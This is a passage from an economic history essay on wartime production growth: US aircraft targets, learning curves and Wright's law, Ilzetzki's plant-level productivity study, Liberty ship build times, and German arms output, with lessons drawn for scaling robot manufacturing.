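The United States met Roosevelt's May 1940 aircraft target in August 1942, 27 months after he set it. He could have meant 50,000 planes in total or 50,000 a year, but the monthly figures show that the country had met both targets by then. Factories had delivered more than 50,000 military planes since his speech, and output first reached a rate of 50,000 a year that month. Many people had thought the target was nearly impossible. Ilzetzki recounts that Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets, two economists who worked on measuring national income, estimated that the country lacked the capacity to meet it.

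The argument resumed in 1942 over much larger targets. That January, Roosevelt asked for 60,000 aircraft and 45,000 tanks that year, then 125,000 aircraft and 75,000 tanks in 1943. Nathan and Kuznets, by then at the War Production Board, compared the whole military programme with what the economy could produce. They concluded that it was too big to finish on time and that pursuing it would waste materials. For example, a factory might use scarce steel on tanks that then sat unfinished for lack of engines. The army's supply chiefs rejected their conclusion at first, but the services later reduced their plans for 1943.

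This time the economists were closer to the truth. Factories made 79 per cent of the aircraft Roosevelt had asked for in 1942 and 68 per cent in 1943. They made 39 per cent of the tanks requested for 1943, but the army had by then decided it needed fewer, so the tank shortfall exaggerates the limits on production. The two episodes suggest that experts can underestimate what one industry will produce in two or three years and still be right that a whole programme is too large, because all the factories draw on the same steel, copper and labour.

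### Rationing materials

Aluminium shows why officials needed to ration materials. Aircraft makers blamed aluminium shortages when they fell behind. In January 1942 Robert Lovett, the War Department official responsible for aviation, protested that the navy was using aluminium for lockers and soda fountains. He warned that the aircraft programme would need more than 80 per cent of the country's supply. In March he wrote that Ford could double its daily output of large aircraft engines if it got enough of the metal.

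At first the government relied mostly on priority ratings, which determined whose orders suppliers filled first. A rating did not guarantee that there was enough metal for every order with that rating. As more orders received high ratings, the ratings became much less useful. Some firms hoarded metal while others ran short.

The *Controlled Materials Plan*, which came into use in the second quarter of 1943, directly rationed quantities of steel, copper and aluminium. Each quarter, the War Production Board estimated the supply of each metal and divided it among agencies such as the army and navy, which then divided their shares among their contractors. An agency that wanted more tanks than its steel allowed had to give up something else, so officials had to settle in advance the conflicts that Nathan and Kuznets had described.

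After the summer of 1943, aluminium limited aircraft production only in isolated cases. *The Production Record* credits the plan with a smoother flow of materials, but factories had also learned to shape aluminium better and the government had built new capacity. The evidence doesn't show how much the plan contributed. Officials had also disagreed about whether metal was the main problem. In March 1943 Charles E. Wilson, chairman of the Aircraft Production Board (not the General Motors president of the same name), blamed poor management for the delays. War production officials accused manufacturers of ordering badly and hoarding, while the Army Air Forces insisted that materials were short.

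### Did mobilisation make manufacturing more productive?

The economic historian Alexander Field argues that mobilisation lowered productivity in manufacturing because firms suddenly had to make products they had little experience with, and shortages left workers and machines idle. Martin's bomber plant in Omaha, for example, had only half its machine tools on the day it was supposed to be fully equipped. Aircraft manufacturers also lost so many workers in 1942 that they had to hire 2,100 people for every 1,000 they added to their workforce.

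Mason and Bossie take the opposite view. They cite Rockoff's estimate that total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labour and capital, grew by nearly 3.5 per cent a year during the war, compared with less than 1 per cent in the following decades. They also cite much faster gains in war industries, including a nearly sevenfold rise in airframe output per hour between 1942 and 1945. Other counts give smaller gains. The Aircraft Resources Control Office, a wartime agency, found that output per employee per working day rose about 2.6 times between July 1941 and July 1944.

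Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Rockoff's estimate covers the whole economy, while Field writes about manufacturing. Productivity can also rise inside weapons plants while falling across manufacturing. Suppose a worker produces $100 worth of cars a day, then moves to a bomber plant, where she produces $40 worth of aircraft a day in the first year and $80 in the third. Productivity at the bomber plant has doubled, but she still produces less than she did before the war.

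Fast improvement after a conversion may be partly a recovery from the inefficiency that the conversion caused, and Army contract prices fit this explanation. Between January 1942 and August 1945 they fell by 31 per cent on average, though some of that came from renegotiating contracts. Prices of medical supplies, which came largely from converted producers, started high and fell by nearly 50 per cent. Crawford and Cook attribute much of this fall to lower conversion costs and larger volumes. Prices of transport equipment, which established firms made with little change from peacetime designs, fell by only about 5 per cent.

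Prices and productivity are different things, so this evidence can't settle whether manufacturing as a whole gained or lost, but it is a reason to be careful with wartime growth rates. A car plant that switched to making robots could improve quickly for two years and still produce less value per worker than when it made cars, at least until its workers and suppliers had learned the new product.

### Britain, the Soviet Union and Japan

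Britain started earlier than the United States. From 1936 its government paid for *shadow factories*, which car makers such as Austin and Rover would run to produce aircraft and engines. Like Willow Run, most of these plants were newly built. British aircraft output rose from about 8,000 in 1939 to 20,000 in 1941, but then took until 1943 to reach 26,000, where it levelled off. In its fastest year of growth, output slightly less than doubled.

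As German troops advanced in the second half of 1941, the Soviet Union shipped more than 1,500 factories east by rail, often with their workers. Aircraft production fell steeply that autumn, then passed its earlier level during 1942. The plants resumed making the kinds of weapons they had made before, so this case is better evidence of how quickly people can reinstall machinery in an emergency than of how quickly a factory can start making an unfamiliar product.

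Japan's aircraft production expanded late, from about 5,000 planes in 1941 to 28,000 in 1944, a doubling time of roughly 14 months. American output in 1944 was a little over three times as large by number. It was about ten times as large by weight, and the Willow Run plant alone produced 92 million pounds of airframes that year, nearly as much as all of Japan, according to *World War II*, an online history of the American aircraft industry.

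## Did building more aircraft make each one cheaper?

Aircraft became much cheaper to build as wartime plants made more of them, partly because of the growth in output itself. Economists still disagree about how much of the drop in cost came from that growth, and about whether plants improved because they had already built many aircraft or because they had more orders than they could easily fill.

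### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, who later headed American aircraft production during the war, proposed a rule for how the cost of an aircraft falls as a plant builds more of the same model. According to Lafond and colleagues, he reputedly used it to forecast wartime costs. *Wright's law* holds that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, meaning all the units made so far, doubles:

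cost of the *n*th unit = cost of the first unit × *n*^(−*b*)

The exponent *b* determines how steeply costs fall. Doubling *n* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*), so the percentage saved at each doubling, called the *learning rate*, is

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−*b*)

A learning rate of 20 per cent corresponds to a *b* of about 0.32. If the first airframe takes 100,000 hours of labour, the second takes 80,000 and the fourth 64,000. The 100th takes about 23,000 and the 1,000th about 11,000. The graph of these figures, called a *learning curve*, is a straight line if both axes are logarithmic.

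Most of the saving in hours comes early. In the example, hours per airframe fall by 77,000 over the first hundred airframes and by only another 12,000 over the next nine hundred. Improvement also slows over time unless the monthly rate of production keeps growing. A plant that makes 100 aircraft a month needs one month to go from 100 to 200 in total, but ten months to go from 1,000 to 2,000, and both doublings cut the hours per airframe by the same percentage.

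Twenty per cent is a realistic figure for the war. Lafond and colleagues fitted a single curve to data on aircraft, ships and trucks, and Ilzetzki reports their estimate of *b* as 0.32.

Wright's proposal was about one model in one plant, but researchers have since applied it to whole industries and even to the world's total output of a product. That is a stronger claim, because it assumes that a factory learns from what its competitors build as well as from its own work. Irwin and Klenow found that this effect was strong among memory chip makers in different countries, but results for other products are mixed.

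### How much plants differed

After the war, the US Air Force commissioned studies from RAND, a research organisation, and others on how the cost of an aircraft would change over a production run. These early studies, including Asher (1956) and Alchian (1963), suggested that experience strongly affected the cost of airframes.

Most of the evidence concerns man-hours per unit, the direct labour needed to build one aircraft. Plants reduced these hours at very different rates. Ilzetzki compiled short histories of four bomber plants, and the table shows how much output per hour rose at each, along with the change in capital (buildings and equipment) per worker.

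| Plant | Main aircraft | Period | Output per hour | Capital per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing, Seattle | B-17 | December 1941 to end of war | rose 3.4-fold | rose 60 per cent |
| Douglas, Santa Monica | A-20 | 1942 to 1945 | more than doubled | fell, then recovered |
| North American, Kansas City | B-25 | early 1943 to mid-1945 | rose almost threefold | nearly doubled |
| Bell, Marietta | B-29 | early 1944 to end of war | rose sevenfold | fell by more than half |

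Bell's sevenfold gain looks exceptional mainly because it is measured from the start of large-scale production, the steepest part of the learning curve. At a learning rate of 20 per cent, a plant has to multiply its cumulative production about 420 times to become seven times as productive, which is feasible only if it has built very few aircraft. Douglas was already making a fairly mature plane. Extra machinery can't fully explain Bell's gain, because output per hour rose sharply while capital per worker fell.

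An aircraft's cost includes materials and equipment as well as labour. Army contract prices fell by an average of 31 per cent, far less than hours fell at these four plants.

Cost savings varied by product as well as by plant. Lafond and colleagues found that costs fell sharply with experience for some military products and much less for others, so they advise against counting on large savings for a product unless its own record shows them. This advice is hard to apply to new products such as humanoid robots, which have only a short record.

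### Why a falling curve doesn't prove that experience cut costs

A product's cost can fall as its cumulative production rises even if experience has no effect. In ordinary markets, a product that becomes cheaper for any reason attracts more buyers, so the lower cost increases output. A plot of cost against cumulative production will still show a learning curve.

Falling prices did not lead the armed forces to buy more bombers, but officials choosing which plants would build them preferred those that seemed likely to deliver quickly. Ilzetzki found clear signs of this in the records. The production lines with the largest cumulative output by May 1945 had generally been more productive already 16 months earlier. Lines that gained more experience than others had also been more productive during the year before, and if anything their lead shrank afterwards. Much of what earlier researchers took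 for learning may therefore have come from efficient plants getting more orders.

Costs can also fall over time because of better materials or techniques borrowed from other industries, regardless of how many aircraft a plant has built. If output grows at a steady exponential rate, cumulative production doubles at regular intervals, which makes the effects of experience and time almost impossible to separate.

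Suppose a product's cumulative production doubles every year and its cost falls by 20 per cent a year. One explanation is that each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent. Another is that the cost falls by 20 per cent a year regardless of output. Both fit the past, but if a crash programme quadruples cumulative production in a single year, the cost should fall by 36 per cent on the first explanation and by only 20 per cent on the second. Anyone who expects a rapid build-up of robot production to make robots cheap is relying on the first explanation.

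### Experience and time in 500 military products

Lafond and colleagues saw the war as a chance to separate the effect of experience from the effect of time, because military output rose quickly, levelled off and then fell. For example, the labour needed to build each Ford M-20 armoured car kept falling more or less continuously, even after monthly output had dropped from its early peak, so the saving could not have come only from running the plant at a high rate. The fall fits a learning curve well, although steady improvement over time could also explain a continuing fall in one product.

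To get a more general answer, the team assembled three datasets. The first contained 152 monthly series on labour productivity in making aircraft, ships and vehicles, some of them from Ford's archives. The second gave the overall fall in unit cost for more than 500 military products, and the third contained Army price indices for ten categories of goods. The researchers also estimated how many units firms had made before the data began, since a plant that has already built 1,000 trucks will learn less from the next 1,000 than a newcomer would.

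They then estimated how much of the fall in costs was associated with each product's own cumulative production and how much with a time trend common to all products. The two contributed about equally. In the earlier example, hours per airframe fell from 100,000 to 11,000 by the 1,000th unit. If experience caused exactly half of that fall in percentage terms, it alone would have cut the hours to about 33,000. The rest of the saving would have come with time, and building faster would not have brought it sooner.

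This is good evidence that large orders can reduce costs, but by less than a simple learning curve implies. Its range of products is a strength, since earlier studies mostly looked at a few aircraft or ships. The team argues that battlefield needs determined demand. That explains which products were ordered more convincingly than which plants made them, since Ilzetzki found that efficiency affected the choice of plant.

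The time trend is also hard to interpret because it includes anything that improved production generally, and some of those improvements, such as new government-funded machinery, resulted from the war effort. In another study of manufacturing plants, Bahk and Gort (1993) found that the effect of calendar time disappeared, or even reversed, once they accounted for the age of the plants' equipment. A peacetime industry that simply waited could not expect the same improvement. Lafond and colleagues also could not tell whether the estimated effect of experience reflected practice on the factory floor or research that grew along with production.

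### The B-17 and the loss of experience

Kazuhiro Mishina reached a different conclusion in *Learning by New Experiences* (1999), a study of Boeing's B-17 plant in Seattle. After accounting for the plant's equipment, he found that productivity stopped growing when Boeing cut production, even though cumulative output was still rising. He therefore rejected cumulative output as the cause of the earlier gains. He argued instead that the plant improved when it had to fill more orders than ever before, which he called "learning by stretching".

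Mishina's evidence on the workforce, which Ilzetzki summarises, makes it unlikely that individual workers' skill was the main cause. Skilled craftsmen had built the early B-17s, but after the United States entered the war many of them enlisted or became supervisors. Their replacements often had no factory experience. From February 1942 the plant lost workers about as fast as it hired them, or faster, and many of those working there when it performed best had been in a factory for only a year or two.

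The organisation of the work improved. The shop floor had become so crowded that people and parts got in each other's way. Managers abolished the central store for finished parts and kept only eight to ten days' supply in small bins near the work. They also divided each plane's assembly into many more sections, so more people could work on it at once without interfering with one another. Better drawings and templates reduced mistakes by new workers.

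Boeing is only one case, and Lafond and colleagues say that Mishina's rejection of cumulative production does not hold across their much larger dataset. The M-20, for example, kept improving after its output fell.

Plants can lose experience as well as gain it, which could reconcile some of these results. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard studied a commercial aircraft maker whose unit costs did not always fall as its cumulative production rose. A model in which past experience gradually lost its value fitted the data much better. Only part of the experience carried over from one generation of the aircraft to the next.

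Ilzetzki cites Benkard's estimate that firms lose 5 per cent of their experience each month. At that rate, a firm keeps 54 per cent of its experience after a year, and if its output is constant, its retained experience levels off at about 20 months' worth of production. Learning then stops, even though the total number of aircraft built keeps rising. If the firm cuts output, its retained experience begins to shrink. This could explain why Boeing's gains stopped, although it was not Mishina's explanation.

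Workers who leave take some experience with them, and wartime plants lost many workers. On average, about 4 per cent of aircraft workers quit each month. At Ford's Willow Run plant, the rate reached 50 per cent in the worst month, which must have made it hard to retain what its workers had learned.

### Did bigger orders make plants more productive?

Before Ilzetzki's study appeared in a journal, the Harvard economist Chodorow-Reich (2021) explained in *Discussion* why its question is hard to answer. Higher productivity can cause a boom, past growth can raise productivity, and a boom can force firms to become more productive. Labour shortages as severe as the war's are also rare, so economists have few cases to compare.

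Ilzetzki needed changes in a plant's orders that were unrelated to its efficiency. He divided aircraft into six broad types, such as bombers, fighters and trainers. For each production line, he predicted demand from the monthly output of the same type at all other plants. He reasoned that military strategy determined how many fighters the country wanted, even if efficiency influenced which plant got the order.

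In August 1943, for example, the Army Air Forces lost 60 of the 376 bombers that took part in a raid on Germany beyond the range of their fighter escorts. The losses strengthened the case for building more fighters, but they had nothing to do with productivity at any particular fighter plant.

Ilzetzki's data cover 61 plants and 83 aircraft models. Each month, the plants reported the labour that went into the last plane they delivered, including work on its subassemblies. He compared changes in productivity between production lines over the same months, so a general improvement across the industry could not explain his result. He measured capital by the floor space in use, because spending on buildings took about nine months to turn into usable space.

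In the final version, published in 2024, Ilzetzki concludes that demand did raise productivity. According to its appendix, a 1 per cent increase in demand raised output per hour by about 0.51 per cent after 12 months, and total factor productivity, which also accounts for capital, by 0.50 per cent. If the same relationship held for large changes, a plant whose orders doubled would produce about 40 per cent more per hour a year later.

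The size of this effect is less certain than its direction. The estimate was 0.2 per cent in slides from 2021 and about a third of a per cent in the 2023 draft. The final figure also depends heavily on the method of predicting demand. A plain comparison of orders and later productivity gives an effect of only 0.03 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If officials had simply favoured efficient plants, this comparison should have overstated the effect. Ilzetzki suggests it came out low because officials also tried to send work to places with spare labour, where plants may have been less productive. That is possible, but readers have to trust his reconstruction of demand because the effect is not directly visible in the data.

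He also tried to separate current demand from accumulated experience. When he allowed for cumulative production, the effect of demand on output per hour was still 0.42 per cent. In the 2023 draft, experience had only a brief effect once he allowed for current production. Plants with high current output usually had high cumulative output too, so he does not claim to have disproved learning from experience. His results would also fit plants learning by building aircraft and forgetting quickly.

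### Why busy plants gained more

The gains were larger at plants that had little spare capacity. Ilzetzki measured capacity use by comparing the hours a plant worked with the hours it would have worked if its busiest shift had run around the clock, seven days a week. The median plant used 52 per cent of its capacity at the end of 1942, against about 35 per cent in peacetime.

A 1 per cent rise in demand increased output per hour by 0.28 per cent at plants whose use of capacity was below the median at the start of the war, and by 0.52 per cent at the others. The difference between the two groups was almost the same for total factor productivity. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity". A plant with idle machines can meet a new order by running them. A plant that is already busy has to pay overtime, typically at one and a half times the normal wage, and wears out its equipment faster, so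 it has more to gain from paying for a better method.

Busy plants were also older on average, but the difference remained when he allowed for age. When he measured each plant's capacity use a year earlier instead of at the beginning of the war, the extra gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The finding is plausible and consistent with Mishina's account of Boeing, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that demand raised productivity in general.

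### What the plants changed

The most important change was probably the move from craft methods to line production. Before the war, aircraft workers made planes largely to order and adjusted parts by hand until they fitted. A Ford executive who visited Consolidated's plant in San Diego compared the work to a tailor making a suit. On a production line, workers assemble interchangeable parts in a fixed sequence, so the parts must fit without adjustment and arrive in the right numbers.

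To see how far the new methods spread, Ilzetzki and his assistants searched newspapers and company reports. They found reports that nearly half of the aircraft plants had adopted mass-production techniques by the end of the war, with an average of three techniques each. In October 1941, for instance, Business Week reported that Martin had installed a conveyor line in Baltimore and halved the labour needed for certain subassemblies. Plants that had built more aircraft tended to adopt more of these techniques a year later, but only if they had been short of capacity early in the war. These counts are rough, since the press may well have missed some changes.

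Line production needed stable designs, so the modification centres made later changes to the finished aircraft. Factories might therefore have saved hours by shifting work to these centres. Ilzetzki checked this for the few centres that worked with a single plant. Their employment grew roughly in line with hours at the factory, and it did not grow faster where the factory's productivity rose faster. The factories' productivity gains therefore do not seem to have come from shifting work to the centres.

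Plants also passed more work to subcontractors and to small feeder plants, often in places with more available workers. At the median plant, the share of hours worked elsewhere rose from about 10 to 30 per cent. This relieved the shortage of space and labour, but it is less clear that it made production more efficient. Managers had to supervise the suppliers and inspect their parts, and in a later Harvard study many executives said that subcontracting was more trouble than it was worth. Subcontracting did not inflate Ilzetzki's productivity figures, because they include the hours spent on subassemblies made elsewhere.

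Plants also tried to reduce absenteeism. The median aircraft plant lost about 5 per cent of its working hours to absence at the start of 1943 and about 7 per cent by the end of the year, but the rate was back to 5 per cent by 1945. North American's plant in Kansas City reduced its rate from 8.2 to 3.2 per cent. It gave war bonds to workers with the best attendance and replaced a six-day week of ten-hour shifts with a five-day week and an extra rotating day off. Better attendance helped plants meet their schedules, but it affected output per hour only indirectly, because that measure excludes the hours of absent workers.

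Some of these gains may have been available only once. Ilzetzki notes that the aircraft industry was perhaps already on the verge of mass production in 1940, and that wartime orders may only have prompted the switch. Robot makers that still assemble small batches by hand could make similar gains, but a car company that applied its existing assembly-line methods to robots would start with much of that improvement.

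Aircraft firms made these changes even though the government reimbursed their costs and so kept most of the savings. A robot maker selling at a fixed price would keep the savings and might try harder to find them. But if it had few competitors, it could have less reason to expand, because selling more robots would lower the price of every robot it sold.

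## Why did a Liberty ship take so much less time to build by 1943?

By 1943 American shipyards took about 40 days to build a Liberty ship, the standard cargo ship of the war, down from about 230 days for the first ones. Much of the saving came from assembling large parts of each ship before the official count of days began and from putting more people to work at once. The labour needed per ship also fell by almost two-thirds, and economists have argued for decades about why. Many yards built the same design at the same time, so their records are useful for studying the effects of practice, but the yards were also adding cranes and machinery as they gained experience.

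### A simple ship and new yards

The Liberty ship's design began with a British order. German submarines were sinking British cargo ships faster than Britain could replace them, and in September 1940 a small group of British shipbuilders came to the United States with plans and the authority to order 60 freighters, according to Invention & Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler’s Blockade*. The US Maritime Commission, the agency that oversaw merchant shipbuilding, adapted the design so that American yards could build it faster and more cheaply. The Liberty ship was 441 feet long, carried about 10,000 tons of cargo and moved at about 11 knots.

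To avoid a bottleneck, the Commission gave Liberty ships an obsolete type of piston engine that weighed 140 tons. Modern ships used steam turbines, which needed precisely cut gears, and the companies that could cut them were already busy with warships. Eighteen companies eventually built the piston engine, and their parts were interchangeable. A robot maker that could not get enough of some precision component might similarly accept a worse machine that more suppliers knew how to build.

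Eighteen yards built 2,710 Liberty ships between 1941 and 1945, an average of about 150 each. The industrialist Henry Kaiser, who led a group of West Coast construction companies, ran several of the best-known yards. His yard at Richmond, California, completed some ships before the yard itself was finished. The workers were mostly new to the job, and many were women who replaced men joining the armed forces. The programme relied largely on newly built yards, so it provides little evidence about reusing an existing factory.

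### Days and man-hours per ship

Shipbuilders usually count building time from the day they lay the keel, the spine along the bottom of the hull. The count ends either at the launch or at delivery, when the finished ship goes to its owner. The First World War average and the standard schedule in the table come from a wartime report in Time magazine.

| Ship or group of ships | Days from keel to launch | Days from keel to delivery |
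|---|---|---|
| West Coast cargo ships, First World War average | not given | 309 |
| *Patrick Henry*, the first Liberty ship | not given | 244 |
| Liberty ships, standard schedule | not given | 105 |
| Liberty ships, 1943 average | not given | 41 |
| *Joseph N. Teal*, September 1942 | 10 | not given |
| *Robert E. Peary*, November 1942 | 4.6 | 7.6 |

The earliest Liberty ships are also said to have taken 355 days on average. The *Patrick Henry* took 244, so either some other yards were far slower or the two figures measure different things.

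The average labour needed to build a ship fell nearly threefold, from 1.4 million man-hours for the early ships to just under 500,000 by 1943. Build time fell more, between five- and ninefold, depending on which early average build time is right.

The rest of the reduction in time came from using more labour per day. A ship that takes 1.4 million hours over 230 days uses about 6,100 hours of work a day. One that takes 500,000 hours over 41 days uses about 12,200. Doubling the daily labour on a ship halves the build time without saving an hour of anyone's work. The lower total of hours accounts for the remaining, nearly threefold, fall. (If the early average was 355 days, daily labour roughly tripled.)

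### How the yards moved work off the slipway

Builders assemble a hull on a slipway, a sloping berth from which they launch the ship. In traditional shipbuilding, they did most of the work there, piece by piece. Only so many people fit inside a half-built hull, and each trade has to wait for another to finish.

The Liberty yards did more of the work before assembling the hull on the slipway. Crews in nearby assembly areas welded steel plates into large sections, such as part of the bottom or one of the bulkheads, the walls that divide a hull. Other crews could work on the deckhouse at the same time. Cranes then lifted the sections onto the slipway, where workers joined them. Naval Gazing (2021), a hobbyist's history of warships, describes four cranes lifting 200-ton deckhouses together. After the launch, workers fitted out the ship in the water while others laid the next keel on the slipway.

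Photographs from the Bethlehem-Fairfield yard in Baltimore show one ship being built in the spring of 1943. Workers were laying the keel plates on day 2. By day 6 the bulkheads below the second deck were in place, and by day 14 the upper deck was up. The ship was ready to launch on day 24. Fitting out would have taken another 17 days if this ship matched the average for that year.

Each crew repeated the same job on one section after another, so a yard could train a newcomer in a single task instead of a whole trade. Boeing divided the work on its B-17s in a similar way.

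Welding made it practical to build ships in large sections. Riveting overlapping plates had accounted for a third of the labour cost of earlier ships, and the Liberty design replaced much of it with welding from the start. This helps explain why a Liberty ship was quicker to build than a First World War cargo ship, but it can't directly explain why a Liberty ship built in 1943 took so much less labour than one built in 1941.

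The official times also leave out some work done after a ship was completed. According to Naval Gazing, yards often sent a completed ship straight to a repair yard to have things like doors ripped out and changed, because making the change during construction would have delayed the ships behind it. Aircraft makers used modification centres for the same reason.

### The *Robert E. Peary*

The fastest Liberty ship was a publicity exercise. In September 1942 Kaiser's Oregon yard launched the *Joseph N. Teal* ten days after laying her keel, with President Roosevelt present. Kaiser told a reporter that the yard could have launched her in eight days but had held her back for him. Richmond's No. 2 yard then set out to halve the time.

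The yard prepared as much of the *Robert E. Peary* as it could in advance, in 250-ton sections, and positioned them for assembly. Workers laid the keel at one minute past midnight on 8 November, had the boilers in by mid-morning, and finished the upper deck the next day. They added the masts and superstructure on the third day and spent the last day on wiring, painting and the remaining welding. The yard launched the ship on the afternoon of 12 November and delivered her three days later.

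The same yard normally took about 50 days to build a Liberty ship, and it could not routinely have gone much faster because there was not enough steel or capacity. People called the *Peary* a "stunt ship", but Kaiser preferred "incentive ship" because she raised his workers' morale. She was usable, sailing within a week of delivery and serving for the rest of the war. But her record build time excludes all the work done on her sections before 8 November, so it measures how fast the yard could join parts it had already made.

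### Experience or equipment?

Searle (1946), in *Productivity changes in selected wartime shipbuilding programs*, documented the gains in labour productivity for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. According to Lafond and colleagues, he found that the rate at which costs fell varied more between yards than between types of ship in the same yard. We would expect the opposite if a ship's design largely determined how fast its cost could fall. Lafond and colleagues take this as evidence that good management made a large difference. Yards also differed in their equipment and local supply of workers, so management may not explain all of the variation.

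In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping attributed the gains mainly to experience, both among individual workers and in how the yards were organised. He argued that conditions were unusually good for learning because the yards had a new product, new mass-production methods and recruits who had never built a ship. For comparison, he cited productivity growth of 5.6 per cent a year in manufacturing. At that pace, cutting the hours per ship from 1.4 million to 500,000 would have taken about 19 years.

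Experience could in principle produce a fall of this size. At a learning rate of 20 per cent, the figure used earlier for aircraft, hours fall by almost two-thirds when a yard's cumulative production grows 25-fold, as it does between the second ship and the fiftieth. The average yard built about 150 ships. But the yards' equipment was also improving over the same months.

Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used records in the National Archives to reconstruct what the yards had invested in physical capital. If a yard opens with a few cranes and adds more every month, its workers spend less time waiting for a lift, so output per worker rises even if nobody has learned anything. A researcher without data on the cranes would credit the whole improvement to experience. Including the new data considerably changed Thompson's estimates of the rate of learning. According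 to Lafond and colleagues' summary, he found that learning had been largely overestimated and that labour productivity improved mostly because of the additional capital.

Thompson made a stronger claim in an earlier version, a working paper of the same title (Thompson, 1997). He concluded that at Calship, one of the largest yards in the programme, more capital per worker, changes in production methods and lower quality together left almost nothing for learning to explain.

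Thompson's evidence seriously weakens Rapping's conclusion, but it doesn't show that practice was unimportant in war production generally. Bell's bomber plant became far more productive while its capital per worker fell. In the shipyards, capital and experience grew together, so how much credit each gets depends on how strongly extra equipment raises output per worker, which is hard to estimate from the same few years of data. Lafond and colleagues, whose data included Searle's ships, credited experience with about half the fall in costs, though that half may include some of the effect of new equipment.

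If equipment was the main reason Liberty ships became faster to build, a robot maker with enough money could fully equip its factory at the start and reach a high output per worker almost immediately. If practice was the main reason, the company would first have to build many robots at a higher cost.

### Learning from other yards, and forgetting

A yard could also learn from ships that other yards had built. *Learning from Experience and Learning from Others* (Thornton and Thompson, 2001) expanded the earlier data to 57 types of ship and looked for these spillovers. It found that spillovers contributed significantly to productivity growth, perhaps more than conventional learning did, but that the benefit one yard got from another's experience was small.

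Both can be true because there were so many yards. The researchers used a measure called Spence's theta, which is 0 if a yard learns nothing from a ship built elsewhere and 1 if it learns as much as from one of its own. For illustration, if theta were only 0.1 and 17 other yards had each built as many ships as the first one, their combined experience would still be worth 1.7 times its own to that yard. Lessons that carried over from one type of ship to another could add to the total. Lafond and colleagues caution that the estimated size of the spillovers depends on how one measures them.

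An earlier study had found only mild spillovers between yards. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) concluded in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* that the knowledge a yard gained through production quickly lost its value. The total number of ships a yard had built would therefore overstate its remaining knowledge. Hiring and firing did not contribute significantly to this result, even though departing workers could have taken knowledge with them.

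Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-estimated the rate of forgetting from original records in the National Archives and found much less of it, possibly none. His data let him adjust for changes in the mix of ships a yard was building. Without that adjustment, the extra hours per ship a yard needed after moving to a more complicated ship could look like forgetting. Benkard's estimate of forgetting at an aircraft maker may therefore be a poor guide to shipyards.

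Yards lost time when they changed products, even if their workers had forgotten nothing. Later in the war, some yards switched from the Liberty to the Victory, a faster cargo ship of broadly similar design. They sometimes had to lay off workers until the yard was ready, or move them from building ships to rebuilding the slipways. During such an interruption, the yards could not maintain the savings they had gained by building the same ship repeatedly. A car plant that switched to robots would be changing its product far more than these yards did.

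### Cracked hulls

Wartime ships suffered nearly 1,500 significant brittle fractures, in which steel snaps instead of bending, and twelve ships broke in half without warning. Three of the twelve were Liberty ships, or about one in every 900 Liberty ships built. One of them, the *John P. Gaines*, sank in November 1943, killing ten people.

Constance Tipper, a metallurgist at Cambridge, found that the steel itself became brittle below a certain temperature, and the North Atlantic could be that cold. The cracks did not start in the welds, though many people blamed hurried work by inexperienced welders. Riveted ships made of the same steel did not have this problem because their plates were separate. A welded hull is effectively one continuous piece of metal, so a crack can keep spreading. A common type of crack began where the square corner of a hatch met a welded seam. Overloading and storms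 added to the stress. The yards later reinforced the ships and made small changes to the hatches.

Thompson measured quality by the probability that a ship would develop dangerous fractures. At Calship, quality fell as output per worker rose, and he concluded in his 2001 article that part of the yards' measured productivity gain came at the expense of quality. This is compatible with Tipper's explanation, since the steel and the welded design could have made every ship vulnerable, while differences in how the yards built them made some more vulnerable than others. Man-hours per ship don't reflect the loss of quality, so they somewhat overstate how much the yards improved.

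It may still have been reasonable for the government to accept lower quality, because it needed ships quickly and had planned for them to last only five years, though some lasted much longer. Robot buyers who expected to replace their machines after a year or two might accept a similar loss of quality, as long as the failures were not dangerous.

### Build times and yearly output

Shorter build times raise yearly output if slipways are the bottleneck. The number of ships a slipway can launch in a year is 365 divided by the number of days each ship occupies it. Time reported that Oregon Shipbuilding expected to deliver twelve Liberty ships in one month from eleven slipways, which works out to about 28 days per ship on each slipway. At that pace, eleven slipways can launch about 143 ships a year, compared with about 40 at 100 days per ship. The higher output also requires three and a half times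 as much steel and as many engines.

Growth from faster building soon runs out. Total build time fell from 230 days to 41. If time on the slipway had fallen in the same proportion, each slipway's output could have risen 5.6-fold, or about two and a half doublings. Any further doubling would have required more slipways or another large cut in build time.

If steel is the bottleneck, faster building brings only a temporary increase in deliveries. Suppose there is enough steel to start one ship a day. When each ship takes 230 days, the yards have 230 ships under construction and finish one a day. When the build time falls to 40 days, they need only 40 under construction, so they deliver an extra 190 ships during the changeover. After that, they go back to finishing one a day.

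American yards delivered 1,896 merchant ships of all types in 1943 and 1,677 in 1944, according to the Otago Daily Times' *AMERICAN SHIP YARDS* (1945). Output fell by 12 per cent in the year after the average build time for a Liberty ship dropped to 41 days. Ships were needed less urgently by then, since Naval Gazing notes that new construction had exceeded losses in every month from December 1942. Some yards were also changing over to Victory ships, and the shipbuilding workforce was shrinking. The yards still came close to meeting the Maritime Commission's schedules, largely because each worker was producing more. At this stage, higher productivity mostly let the yards complete their planned ships with fewer workers.

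## How did German arms output grow under bombing?

Unlike the United States, Germany expanded its arms production under bombing. Its output roughly tripled between early 1942 and July 1944, while British and American aircraft dropped a growing weight of bombs on its cities and factories. Albert Speer, Hitler's architect, became armaments minister in February 1942 and presented the increase as a miracle of organisation. The case would support very optimistic forecasts for robot production if he really tripled output in two and a half years by reorganising existing factories, but slower forecasts if the growth depended on years of earlier investment.

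### The index and its base month

Most accounts of the "armaments miracle" rely on a monthly index that Speer's ministry commissioned and the statistician Rolf Wagenführ published after the war. Its compilers valued tanks, ships, guns and ammunition at 1943 prices and measured aircraft by weight. They set average output in January and February 1942 at 100. The figures below come from *Anhang*, a German statistical appendix that reprints the index.

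| Period | All arms | Aircraft | Tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 average | 98 | 97 | 81 |
| 1942 average | 142 | 133 | 130 |
| 1943 average | 222 | 216 | 330 |
| February 1944 | 231 | 186 | 460 |
| July 1944 | 322 | 367 | 589 |
| December 1944 | 263 | 224 | 598 |

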